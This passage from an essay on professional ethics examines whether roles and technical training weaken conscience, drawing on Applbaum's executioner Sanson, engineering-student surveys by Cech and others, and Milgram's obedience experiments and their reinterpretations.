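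The valve report is much closer to a lawyer's written opinion than to a speech in court. The customer had no expert of his own watching the twelfth run, and he will read the report as the company's honest account of its valve. Wendel's theory is among the most sympathetic to dutiful professionals in legal ethics, but under it the engineer would still be forbidden to send the report.

### The executioner of Paris

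Applbaum (1995), in *Professional Detachment*, chose about the hardest case for anyone who thinks a role can make an act right. Charles-Henri Sanson was an executioner in Paris for more than 40 years and, according to MPR News' *What decapitation tells us about human nature* (2014), put almost 3,000 people to death. Louis XVI appointed him, and he kept his post during the Revolution, when he took up the guillotine and served each faction in turn, often executing people he had previously worked for. Applbaum writes the best defence of Sanson he can devise, as Sanson's side of an argument with the Parisian writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26*, a handout for a philosophy of law course, goes through the argument step by step.

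Mercier begins by calling Sanson a man who kills for pay. Sanson replies that doctors and soldiers are paid too, and that his trade has high standards, which other executioners are best placed to judge. Mercier wants a reason that would persuade somebody who isn't an executioner. Sanson then appeals to the rule of law. A court decides who dies, and he carries out the sentence. If he acted on his own view of the sentence, a prisoner's fate would depend on the executioner's opinions.

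Mercier says the law may require executions, but it doesn't require anybody to become an executioner. Sanson finds it incoherent to approve of the punishment and despise the man who inflicts it on the public's behalf. Mercier then accuses him of having no integrity, since he kills for any boss. Sanson denies that he follows commands blindly. He says he serves social order, which depends on only the state having the power to punish, and he would resign if the state became so unstable that his work no longer helped to preserve order. He argues that without an executioner, crowds would take their own revenge, and that he alone could execute Robespierre, though plenty of citizens would gladly have killed him. He accepts that this commits him to executing innocent people whom a proper court has condemned.

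Mercier's last proposal is that Sanson kill no one extra and only refuse some of the killings his office requires. Sanson answers that refusing some would change what he was doing in all the others. If he executed only the prisoners he personally thought deserved it, every execution would express his own verdict, and he would be a hired assassin. He therefore thinks a person should judge a role as a whole, decide whether a life in it is worthy, and then accept what it brings.

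Sanson does not fit the good robot critique very well. Applbaum contrasts him with Eichmann, who used official language and the authority of his superiors to avoid facing what he did. A man who works a guillotine can hardly be unaware of what he does, and Sanson was so notorious that people kept asking him to explain himself. Unlike MacIntyre's railwayman, he has thought about his job and can defend it.

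Applbaum nevertheless built the defence to make readers uneasy about it. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), he notes that Sanson's arguments strikingly resemble those of politicians, lawyers, business executives and journalists, and argues that roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" for acts that would otherwise be wrong. He imagines two countries. In Badland, people cheat one another for their own gain, selling worthless paintings and dumping toxic waste near their neighbours' homes. In Roland, people do the same things, but always as faithful trustees of somebody else, and pride themselves on their virtue. The toxic waste is just as bad for the neighbours in Roland. Applbaum thinks that a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force, so a professional can't justify her conduct by saying that she promised a client.

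He also separates what an institution may allow from what a person inside it may do. A society may do well to let conflicting opinions circulate, but this gives nobody a good reason to spread something she believes is false. Giving an act a new name also does not stop the old name from applying. A lawyer who deliberately causes a false belief is lying, even if she calls it zealous advocacy. By the same reasoning, an engineer who "excludes an anomalous run" has also hidden a failure.

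Sanson's best argument also counts against the valve engineer. His detachment depends on never choosing whom to execute, and a valve tester can be detached in the same way by reporting every result. As long as she includes every run, the result is not her opinion, but if she drops one because somebody doubts it, she is also choosing to keep the other eleven. Sanson could at least point to a court's sentence, while the engineer has only the decision of a manager who wants the report finished and who neither heard the other side nor looked at the rig.

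### Three practical reasons to defer

In most workplaces, the usual reasons for doing as one is told are more practical than arguments about democracy and the rule of law. People who work together need to be able to rely on one another. In safety work, fixed procedures often do better than individual judgement. Each worker also sees only part of the facts.

Conscientious people put up with decisions they think mistaken because colleagues need to rely on one another. A boiler designer relies on the valve maker's figures, and an installer relies on the designer's drawings. None of them could work if the others reopened settled questions whenever they had doubts. A colleague who did this would be hard to work with even if she was usually right, because nobody could plan around her. In *Virtue Ethics and Legal Ethics*, Dare applies the point to lawyers, arguing that a client needs to know what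 moral code his lawyer will follow, so the code must be "public and uniform, not personal and opaque".

In the case of the failed run, this reason counts against the engineer. Her manager relies on her to finish the report, but the customer relies on the report as a record of the tests, and only the customer's reliance helps to keep boilers safe. Because the customer doesn't know about the omission, the decision to leave out the run is almost completely opaque to them. She would have a defence if the company had published its rule for excluding runs and she had followed it, since the customer could then have interpreted the eleven passes correctly.

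The case for fixed procedures is that someone who writes a test procedure in advance has time to think and doesn't know which result will be convenient, unlike an engineer deciding at the end of the day with a customer waiting. Luban reports that even William Simon, a legal scholar who wants lawyers to ask what justice requires in each case, allows that a lawyer short of time must fall back on "presumptive responses to broad categories of situations". Procedures should do best where the same situation recurs and somebody checks the results, as with a pilot's checklist before take-off. They do worse in situations that their writers never imagined. Even a good procedure will sometimes give the wrong answer, and its defenders have to accept this in exchange for fewer mistakes overall.

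This reason doesn't help the engineer either. A procedure that calls for twelve runs requires twelve results, and any sensible rule for discarding one would require somebody to find and record the fault first. Dropping a run on a hunch, after seeing it fail, is the kind of improvised judgement that procedures exist to prevent. If the company's manual did require staff to drop suspect runs, most of the blame would pass to whoever wrote the rule, but the report would mislead the customer just as much.

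The engineer's limited view of the facts gives her a partial excuse. People on a large project rarely see the other teams' tests or know why the company rejected the design they preferred, so something may seem wrong to a worker only because she hasn't been told everything. The manager might remember three earlier faults on the same rig. If the engineer trusted him about that, she reasonably believed that the run meant nothing, and she deserves less blame than someone who thought the valve was defective and hid it.

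But this excuses her belief about the rig, not her silence about the run. The customer knows even less than she does. If people who know less should defer to those who know more, those who know more have to share what they know. Otherwise, the people deferring to them are guessing. She could also easily have learned more by asking the manager why he suspected the rig.

### Where deference stops

All of these defenders accept limits on what a job can oblige people to do. Wendel sets a high bar for departing from professional duties, but describes them as "presumptive, not conclusive". Sanson, as Applbaum imagines him, would resign from a state that could no longer keep order. Luban and Wendel describe a view on which someone may break the rules of a role when doing so best serves the role's purpose. If the purpose of testing valves is to tell people how valves behave, an engineer who restores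 the failed run against instructions is doing her job better than the manager is doing his. Manifestly wrong or illegal instructions bind nobody, and the law of superior orders draws the same line for soldiers.

Defenders of roles can use this limit to condemn serious wrongdoing without appealing to anyone's private morality. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American government lawyers wrote more than half a dozen secret opinions approving torture by the CIA. Luban and Wendel say the opinions were legally unsound and some were absurd. Helping with torture is a grave evil for anyone, but these lawyers also failed as lawyers, because they told the president and the CIA what they wanted to hear instead of what the law required.

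Defenders of conscience reply that somebody still has to recognise when an instruction is too wrong to follow. An exclusionary reason is a reason to disregard certain considerations, but a worker can't tell that an instruction is manifestly wrong without looking at some of them. If Luban is right that deferring is itself a judgement, she has to keep making that judgement for as long as she defers. After twenty years of disregarding those considerations, she may be unable to notice the one order she ought to refuse. Wendel concedes much of this. He and Luban write that a lawyer will avoid unnecessary wrongdoing only if she still hesitates over the wrongdoing her work makes necessary. If so, qualms are part of being good at the job, and an employer that trains its staff out of them will have workers who can't tell when to refuse.

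The best answer to this is that spotting a manifest wrong takes much less than a complete moral outlook. Nobody needs a theory of justice to see that a certificate is forged. That is true, and it makes the limit more usable than its critics suggest, but keeping within the limit is still a modest achievement. Woolley (2019), in *Is Positivist Legal Ethics an Oxymoron?*, argues that the approach she shares with Wendel identifies lawyers' legal duties, not their moral ones. A lawyer who has met all her legal duties can still ask whether she acted well.

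Most trouble in technical work is also not manifest. The memo *Political Enthusiasm and Engineering Ethics* (1978) observes that when a product is clearly unsafe, an engineer knows what to do and needs only the courage to do it. The harder problems arise when she worries that nobody has investigated its safety enough. The valve is one of these harder problems. It may be sound, so an engineer who refuses only when danger is manifest would send the report, though the engineering codes' rules on honesty would still forbid it.

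## Does technical training weaken moral concern? The evidence

Defenders of conscience and defenders of roles both rely on workers being able to recognise a serious wrong. The good robot critique implies that training weakens this ability. Schmidt and Chiodo inferred this from exams and exercises. Erin Cech, an American sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering, instead measured students before and after their training.

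### What Cech found

Cech followed students who started engineering degrees in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. Her best-known article on them, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), covers 326 students, more than half of them at MIT.

She asked students how much three things mattered to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. She also asked how important four things, such as helping others in need, were to them personally, and averaged those answers into a score for "social consciousness". Students answered in their first year and again in their third or fourth. Those who took engineering jobs answered again 18 months after graduating.

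An earlier report on 245 students from the same project, Cech's *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), gives the average answer to each question.

| How important is it? | First year | Third or fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| *To a successful career* | | |
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |
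| *To the student personally* | | |
| Improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 |
| Helping others in need | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Being active in the community | 2.87 | 2.68 |
| Promoting racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 |

The career questions used a scale from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important). Cech's reports are inconsistent about whether the scale for the personal questions ended at 4 or 5.

In the larger 2014 sample, the average social consciousness score fell from 2.94 to 2.74, the same drop as if one student in five had marked all four items a step lower and nobody else had changed. First-year scores typically lay about 0.7 from the average, so this is a small effect by the usual standards of survey research. In NSPE's interview *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech said she had thought the answers might stay flat, but all her measures fell significantly,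 and they were still lower among the graduates working as engineers.

Among the career questions, answers to the one closest to professional ethics changed least. The largest fall was in ratings for understanding how people use machines, but a student who learns she will spend her career designing pipe supports may rate that lower without caring less about people. None of the questions is about obedience, and someone who loses interest in community work may still refuse to falsify a report.

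Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" made up of three beliefs. Engineers come to think that social and political questions have no place in technical work, that technical skills are worth more than social ones, and that people get ahead through talent and effort, so the poor are mostly to blame for their poverty. Students pick up these beliefs partly from what their courses reward. On a scale of 1 to 4, first-year students rated their programme's emphasis on maths and science at 3.73 and its emphasis on ethical and social issues at 2.81. When Cech was an engineering student and asked in class about access and equality, her professor and classmates found the questions odd.

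She supports the explanation by showing that students who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and general education in their first year lost less concern later. She calls this relationship causal, which is too strong. The same students supplied both answers, and those who already care about society may be more likely to notice an emphasis on ethics. The link is also weak. Together with sex and college, the emphasis students saw accounted for less than 6 per cent of the variation in how much their concern changed. Students who came to think that their programme emphasised ethics less than they had first supposed ended up with more social concern than average, so some evidently noticed the message and rejected it.

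### Training, selection or age

Engineering programmes may weaken their students' moral concern, as Cech thinks. They may instead attract and keep people who already care less. Or most people may be more idealistic at 18 than at 22, whatever they study.

Because Cech followed the same people, she can rule out the idea that engineering merely attracts the unconcerned, which might explain low scores on arrival but not a later fall. She can less easily rule out the effect of students leaving, because the 2010 report counts only those who stayed in engineering. Over any four years, some people become more concerned and others less. If students whose concern held up were more likely to switch to another subject, those who stayed would show an average decline even if engineering had changed nobody.

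There is some evidence that socially concerned students are more likely to leave engineering. Bielefeldt (2017), in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, measured the social attitudes of new engineering students at one large American university and later checked who had left. Among those who entered in 2011, 45 per cent of the most socially concerned had left engineering, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The gap was smaller in the next two groups and slightly reversed in the last, which she had followed for only three semesters. None of these differences was statistically significant. An earlier interview study that she describes found a much larger gap, but it had only 34 students. Seven of the ten who had chosen engineering mainly to help people left, compared with about one in six of the others. None said they left only because engineering gave them too little opportunity to help others.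 They also mentioned dull courses, unsupportive staff and a lack of choice.

Cech surveyed only engineering students, so her study cannot rule out age as an explanation. Older studies found that engineering students were less committed to social action than students in other fields, but that gap could have existed before the students enrolled.

A later survey weakens the case that either training or age reduces moral concern. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, asked students nearly the same four personal questions at Arizona State, Brigham Young, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue between 2015 and 2019. The average score was 2.97 in the first year and 2.95 in the last. If engineering degrees generally reduced moral concern, or if everyone's idealism faded at that age, these students' scores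 should have fallen too.

Their students also lived through the 2016 election and a national argument about race, and they rated promoting racial understanding higher at the end than at the start. In Cech's group, ratings on that question had fallen more than on any other personal question. Some of these answers may reflect the news more than the curriculum. The students were also volunteers, and only 226 of the original 757 answered all three surveys, although those who dropped out had started with similar scores.

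Howland and colleagues came closer than Cech to asking about obedience. By their last year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, the opposite of what the good robot critique predicts. But the same students had also become more willing to displace responsibility, one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement. Their overall moral disengagement stayed level because two other mechanisms weakened. The students may have become less loyal to employers in principle but more willing to treat a boss as responsible for what they do.

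More recently, Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*, surveyed 124 Georgia Institute of Technology students on entry in 2017 and again in 2021. General social awareness did not change significantly, but the students' desire to help others through their profession fell by about 0.2 on a seven-point scale. The researchers also asked each student to divide ten stones among eight career priorities, so that nobody could rate everything as very important. On average, students gave salary 0.4 of a stone more in 2021 than in 2017, but did not give significantly more to helping others. Two in five of the students were not engineers, so the overall changes cannot be attributed to engineering alone.

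Interviews with 19 of them suggested that their awareness had grown but none had changed their plans. Thirteen had developed a stronger sense of social responsibility, though most only slightly. Several felt less able to change anything than before, sometimes because of a summer internship. One computer science student described having "two different identities" that sometimes conflicted morally, and expected to keep her social projects for her spare time. MacIntyre would call this compartmentalisation, although she was well aware of it, unlike the power company executives he studied.

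### Applying anyway

Choosing a first employer is an early test of whether such awareness affects what people do. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents first listed the companies they had applied to and ranked their job priorities. They then said how they would feel about their work being used to serve the military, exploit workers, harm the environment, invade privacy or damage mental health. If respondents objected to a practice but had applied to a company connected with it, the survey showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked what they thought of it.

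Pay ranked first of the six listed considerations, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns ranked last, at 5.0. About two thirds of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 22 per cent were strongly concerned about invading privacy and 23 per cent about harming mental health. Fewer people were concerned about military work, with 30 per cent concerned and 48 per cent not concerned at all.

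Among people whose applications conflicted with their concerns, between 50 and 83 per cent, depending on the issue, already knew something about the company's conduct. After seeing the examples, only 55 per cent said they were less likely to apply. Of those who would not change their minds, about a fifth said the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns, about a fifth wanted to know more about the particular role, and about a fifth thought no large company was clean or offered some other moral argument. Others said the company would hire somebody else.

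The pressure differed by country. Canadians tended to write about needing any job, and one said they would "take internships from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Americans wrote more about reward, and one said that whether they applied depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". Both were willing to compromise their values, but avoiding homelessness is a far better excuse than seeking reward.

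Most of this looks more like yielding to pressure than failing to notice. In terms of the three parts of conscience, these students noticed the issue and judged it to be a problem, but applied anyway. They are more like the valve engineer who deletes the failed run out of fear than Mills's cheerful robot, who wouldn't have been troubled.

However, the survey is poorly suited to finding people who overlook ethical issues, because it presents each issue to them. It may also have prompted some to claim a concern they hardly felt. Some answers do show poor judgement. One student wasn't worried about companies collecting data on millions of people because "I don't have anything to hide". Another said of products that harm mental health that "People need more self control". Applying for a job is also a smaller step than accepting it. The respondents were volunteers, and nobody had questioned them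 before they started their degrees, so the study can't show whether studying computer science made them more willing to compromise.

They did underestimate one another's concern about privacy. While 22 per cent were strongly concerned, only 1 per cent thought this was the typical view in their field. People who believe that nobody around them shares an objection have a good reason to keep it to themselves. One student who helped with the research asked to remain anonymous, for fear of damaging their career.

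### Does teaching ethics change conduct?

Nearly all of these students had attended universities that taught computing ethics, and they still ranked ethics last. Students without that teaching might have cared even less, so this doesn't show that it failed. But it may not have addressed the decision they were about to face. Abdalla and colleagues read syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents and found only one that presented students as future workers with moral choices of their own. An earlier review of such courses found none that covered military uses of technology, which may help explain why fewer students worried about them.

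Most research on ethics teaching measures what students say or how they score on tests. Abdalla and colleagues describe experiments by Horton and colleagues in which first-year computer science students reported more interest and confidence in ethics after a short module. Adding modules in the same term did not raise their confidence further. The gains faded between terms, and a new module restored them. The modules seem to have worked more as temporary reminders than as a lasting influence on character.

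Students' scores on moral reasoning tests can rise while some of their conduct gets worse. Harding and colleagues tested 450 American engineering students twice, two years apart. According to Howland and colleagues, the students' moral reasoning scores rose and they did more voluntary work, but they also became more likely to cheat. Rea, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Cultivating Ethical Engineers in the Age of AI and Robotics*, suggest why moral reasoning may not carry over into conduct. Students learn to apply codes and theories to invented cases, but real problems come with no sign of which code or theory to use, or that one is needed. A student who opens a case study about a missing test run already knows that the run matters, while the valve engineer has only a row in a spreadsheet and a manager who wants the report.

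The evidence closest to conduct is more encouraging. In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech report a survey of more than 500 working engineers. Those who had training in ethics and public welfare were 30 per cent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action. Some of the extra action probably results from the extra noticing, since people can't act on a problem they haven't seen.

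These figures come from engineers' own accounts of their education and behaviour. Engineers who care about ethics may take more of these courses and remember them better, and those who have reported a fault may recall a lecture on it that less outspoken colleagues have forgotten. But if the courses explain even part of the difference, technical training can strengthen moral concern as well as weaken it, depending on what it includes.

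At Georgia Tech, only 20 per cent of students said they dealt with social responsibility at least monthly in courses for their main subject, while 59 per cent discussed it that often with friends and 68 per cent explored it by themselves. In the interviews, students said most of what had changed their minds came from friends, family and the news. Schiff and colleagues recommend better courses and more learning from other students.

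### The comparison that would decide it

Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern*, plan to ask engineering students at five California State University campuses Cech's questions every year, starting in autumn 2025. The university's students are generally much poorer than those Cech studied, and far fewer are white, so the results should show whether the decline also occurs at other kinds of colleges. But the study will include only engineering students, so it still could not separate the effect of an engineering degree from the effect of getting older.

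To test whether technical training weakens moral concern, researchers would have to survey students before their first class, in engineering and in other subjects at the same universities, and compare those who began with similar levels of concern. They would also have to keep surveying students who changed subject. The fairest comparison might be between applicants who only just won a place on an engineering course and those who only just missed one and studied something else, because both groups would have wanted the same career. Ethics teaching needs a similar test. A university with more applicants than places on an ethics course could admit students by lottery and later compare how the two groups behave.

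The students should complete a task as well as answer questions. Researchers could give each student a log of twelve valve tests, one of which failed, and ask for a one-page report to a customer. The instructions would not mention ethics. Half the students would also receive a supervisor's note saying that the test rig was probably faulty. The task needs no engineering knowledge, so history students could do it too.

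If technical training dulls moral concern, engineering students should leave out the failed run more often in their final year than in their first, while history students should not. If age is responsible, both groups should change alike. If engineering attracts people who care less, its students should leave out the run more often than history students from the start. If it drives out those who care more, the students who leave should be the ones who had reported the run. Students who leave out the run without the supervisor's note have either missed its importance or decided for themselves that it doesn't matter, while those who leave it out only when they get the note are deferring to the supervisor.

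## Were Milgram's participants obedient instruments?

Students who leave out the failed run only when a supervisor hints at it are deferring to someone in charge. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, did the most famous research on that kind of deference more than sixty years ago. He wanted to know how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger because an official-looking person told them to. His theory of the "agentic state" describes almost exactly the person that supporters of the good robot critique have in mind. Other psychologists have since re-examined his recordings and run new versions of the experiment, and they disagree about whether his participants were obeying at all.

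### The experiment and its variations

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, including postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers, for what he told them was a study of memory. Each man met a supposed fellow volunteer, a likeable accountant who secretly worked for Milgram, and the two drew slips of paper to decide who would be teacher and who would be learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role. The experimenter, a stern biology teacher in a grey coat, strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist.

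The teacher read out pairs of words and then tested the learner's memory of them. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch on a shock generator, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and, for the last two, only "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but the teacher, who had been given a real 45-volt shock, didn't know that. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

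Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the outcome, and on average they thought about 1 per cent of people would reach the last switch, at 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, nine more at the next five switches, and 26 of the 40 reached the last one. Few of them did it calmly. Men sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. A businessman who had arrived smiling later pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but he obeyed to the end.

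Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment in 1961 and 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compares them using his original data sheets. These are some of the most informative versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, pounds on the wall (the 1963 study) | 26 of 40 |
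| Learner in another room, cries out in protest | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, telling the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
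| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

In the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment where continuing meant obeying, 323 of 740 participants (43.6 per cent) reached the last switch. The familiar claim that two thirds of people will obey is therefore true of a few versions and badly wrong about others. Nick Haslam and his colleagues found eight features that each independently affected obedience. The strongest was whether the experimenter told participants to raise the voltage or left the choice to them. Some details that textbooks stress, such as whether the sessions took place at Yale or in a dingy office in Bridgeport, had little or no effect.

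The top row of the table is probably the most relevant to technical work. These participants read out questions while somebody else gave the shocks, much as the valve engineer writes a report that somebody else will use to sell the valve, and almost all of them continued to the end. Bandura would call this diffusion of responsibility. The bottom row is awkward for the good robot critique, whose strongest example is the employee who serves the employer's interest without being told to. When Milgram's volunteers could choose the shock level, they almost never gave severe shocks. They had no reason to, since nobody had said that the study needed high voltages, but this means that the experiments are evidence about people who receive instructions and much weaker evidence about people who anticipate them.

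### The agentic state

Milgram's 1963 paper lists 13 features of the situation that might explain the result, including Yale's reputation, the worthy purpose of the study and the lack of time to think. According to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, he settled on the agentic state as his explanation only in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*. He argued there that people usually act autonomously and judge what they do, but under an authority they may enter the agentic state, in which they see themselves as the instrument of another person's will. They then feel responsible to the authority for doing the job properly, but not for its effects on other people.

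The obvious objection to calling Milgram's participants obedient instruments is that they sweated and were distressed. In a 2018 virtual-reality version of the experiment, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues also found people trying to help the learner while they obeyed. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text that shares its title with Milgram's book, describe participants stressing the right answer as they read out the options. People who had handed over their conscience would have no reason to help the learner.

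The psychologists Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski still think Milgram was largely right. In their view, a person in the agentic state can know that he is doing harm and be miserable about it, yet feel unable to withdraw. Critics commonly object that someone in this state should respond better to orders than to requests. They point out that only the last of the experimenter's four replies was really an order, and that it worked worst. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from a person in authority already sounds like an order, and that the fourth reply also broke a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. But Milgram's 1963 paper records only a promise that they could keep the money whatever happened. A better answer is that the experimenter used the fourth reply only on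 people who had already resisted three times, so it was bound to fail often.

Evidence on responsibility fits the theory only loosely. After the sessions, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had refused gave themselves the largest share. Those who had obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, although the theory predicts a much larger difference. Grzyb and Dolinski fairly point out that the men answered afterwards, when they had started to blame themselves, and may have felt differently during the sessions. But this defence and the one about distress together make the theory hard to disprove. If calm obedience, anguished obedience and later acceptance of responsibility are all consistent with an agentic state, the term describes little more than the fact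 that the person obeyed.

The theory also doesn't explain why 14 men stopped even though they were in the same room with the same grey-coated experimenter. Clark McCauley, a psychologist at Bryn Mawr College, makes this objection in *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* (McCauley, 2025), a review of a book that tries to revive Milgram's theory.

### Feeling less like the author of the act

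The book is by Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University who studies obedience with real shocks and no deception. In her early experiments, two strangers sat across a table from each other with electrodes on their hands. One pressed either a button that gave the other a painful shock or a button that did nothing. In some rounds this participant chose freely and earned five pence for each shock, and in others the experimenter stood over her and told her which button to press. Then the two swapped places.

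Caspar asked participants how responsible they felt and also had them estimate the short delay between each press and the tone that followed it. People tend to judge the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they meant to act than when, say, a machine moves their finger. Psychologists therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of having made something happen. In Caspar's experiments, people gave longer estimates under orders than when they chose for themselves, and they also said they felt less responsible.

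This is the best experimental support for Milgram's idea, because people can't easily adjust the estimates to make themselves look good. Its main gap, McCauley notes, is that Caspar never asked how responsible people thought the experimenter was. Someone can feel less like the author of an act without believing that responsibility has passed to the person giving the orders, and Milgram's theory requires both. Caspar's volunteers also received shocks, which may have made giving them seem fair.

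In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), Caspar reported that only 27 of the roughly 800 people she had tested disobeyed her, 21 of them to spare the other person. That was too few to tell whether refusing restores the sense of agency. A later design produced more refusals. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, Le and Caspar (2026) told 70 people in Ghent to shock a stranger in 64 out of 96 rounds. Each participant wore headphones in a separate room and watched the stranger's hand twitch on a screen. On average they defied the order to shock in 22.4 per cent of rounds.

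People's estimates of the delay were about 30 milliseconds shorter when they refused to give a shock than when they obeyed and gave one, which suggests that refusing made them feel more in control. But the estimates were almost as short when people obeyed an order *not* to shock, so the weaker sense of agency may have come from hurting someone rather than from following an order. Le and Caspar had too few cases of people giving shocks against orders to separate these explanations. At most, the results suggest that the valve engineer will feel less like the author of an omission her manager asked for, not that she will have lost the ability to judge it.

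### Believers in the cause

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's participants were not passive. *Working Toward the Experimenter* (Reicher, Haslam and Smith, 2012) argues that people carry out harmful instructions when they identify with the authority's purpose, which here was scientific progress. On this theory, called engaged followership, a participant continues only while the experimenter and his science matter more to him than the learner does. This explains why people gave fewer shocks when the learner was close by or a friend. It also fits Schmidt's professional, who has taken on her superiors' outlook, much better than Milgram's theory does, and it makes her more blameworthy because she supports what she is doing.

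Reicher and colleagues tested the idea by describing 15 of Milgram's versions to psychologists and students, and asking how far a participant in each would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. The ratings tracked the actual results. The test is indirect because the raters were guessing about other people's feelings. Le and Caspar add that the raters knew the ratings concerned Milgram's work and had heard that identification with the experimenter was high. Grzyb and Dolinski found that the expert raters thought participants in Milgram's main later version identified more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet nearly two thirds of those participants went to the end.

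The theory's supporters also have evidence from Milgram's own participants. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, went through a box of the participants' responses in Yale's archive and were struck by how glad people were to have taken part. They argue that the experimenter had persuaded participants that they were contributing to something good. However, Jarrett explains in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (2017) that these people were answering a survey Milgram posted to them weeks or months after the experiment. By then they knew what the study was for and that nobody had received a shock, so they had good reason to feel better about taking part.

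Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that the actor who played the experimenter had secretly recorded with participants straight after their sessions. Of these, 46 were with people who had gone to 450 volts and 45 with people who had refused. Jarrett reports how often the obedient participants gave each kind of reason. The figures add up to more than 100 because one person could give several reasons.

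- 72 per cent said that the learner had not really come to harm.
- Just under 60 per cent said that they were following instructions.
- Fewer than 25 per cent mentioned the importance of the experiment, even on a generous reading.
- About 10 per cent said that they were keeping to a bargain, having taken the money.

Only six of the 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". If commitment to science had led most people to continue to the last switch, more would surely have mentioned it when a scientist asked why they went on. The replies support Milgram's explanation somewhat better, but "I was following instructions" may be either a description of why someone continued or an excuse for it.

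The most common reply must be reconciled with the 1963 study, in which participants rated the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14 for pain. The two are compatible because the experimenter had assured participants that the shocks were painful but did no lasting damage. Some people may also have invented their doubts afterwards. One man told the interviewer, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me", which is close to the defence of deference that applies in most workplaces. He assumed that someone who knew more had checked, as the valve engineer may assume her manager has checked the rig. Both would have been right to trust someone who had checked, but neither asked whether anyone had.

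Haslam and Reicher replied that the interviews could be consistent with their theory of engaged followership. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, were unconvinced. They think different explanations apply to different people, and that engaged followership is one of them.

Le and Caspar's study tested the theory directly by asking participants how strongly they identified with the experimenter, then comparing the higher-scoring half with the lower-scoring half. The two halves refused equally often. By their calculation, the results were about five times as likely if identification made no difference as if it did. But participants rated the experimenter only after the task, so what they had done could have influenced their answers. The lower half also averaged 4.5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so the study compared people who identified with her somewhat with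 people who identified with her a good deal, and hardly anyone actively disliked her or her research.

Stronger evidence against the scientific form of engaged followership comes from a 2025 experiment in which Grzyb and colleagues told some participants that the memory test was purely a commercial marketing exercise. These participants obeyed as readily as those who thought they were helping science. A supporter of the theory could say that people can identify with a company's aims too. That may be true, and it would suit Schmidt's argument, but if people embrace any purpose a stranger mentions on arrival, the theory loses most of what distinguished it from obedience. The best evidence for engaged followership comes from experiments by Megan Birney and colleagues, reported in Young (2024), in which people who thought the research important were more willing to continue a task they believed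 was harmful. According to Le and Caspar, at least some of this work had participants assign insulting adjectives to pictures of social groups, which is very different from hurting someone who is screaming.

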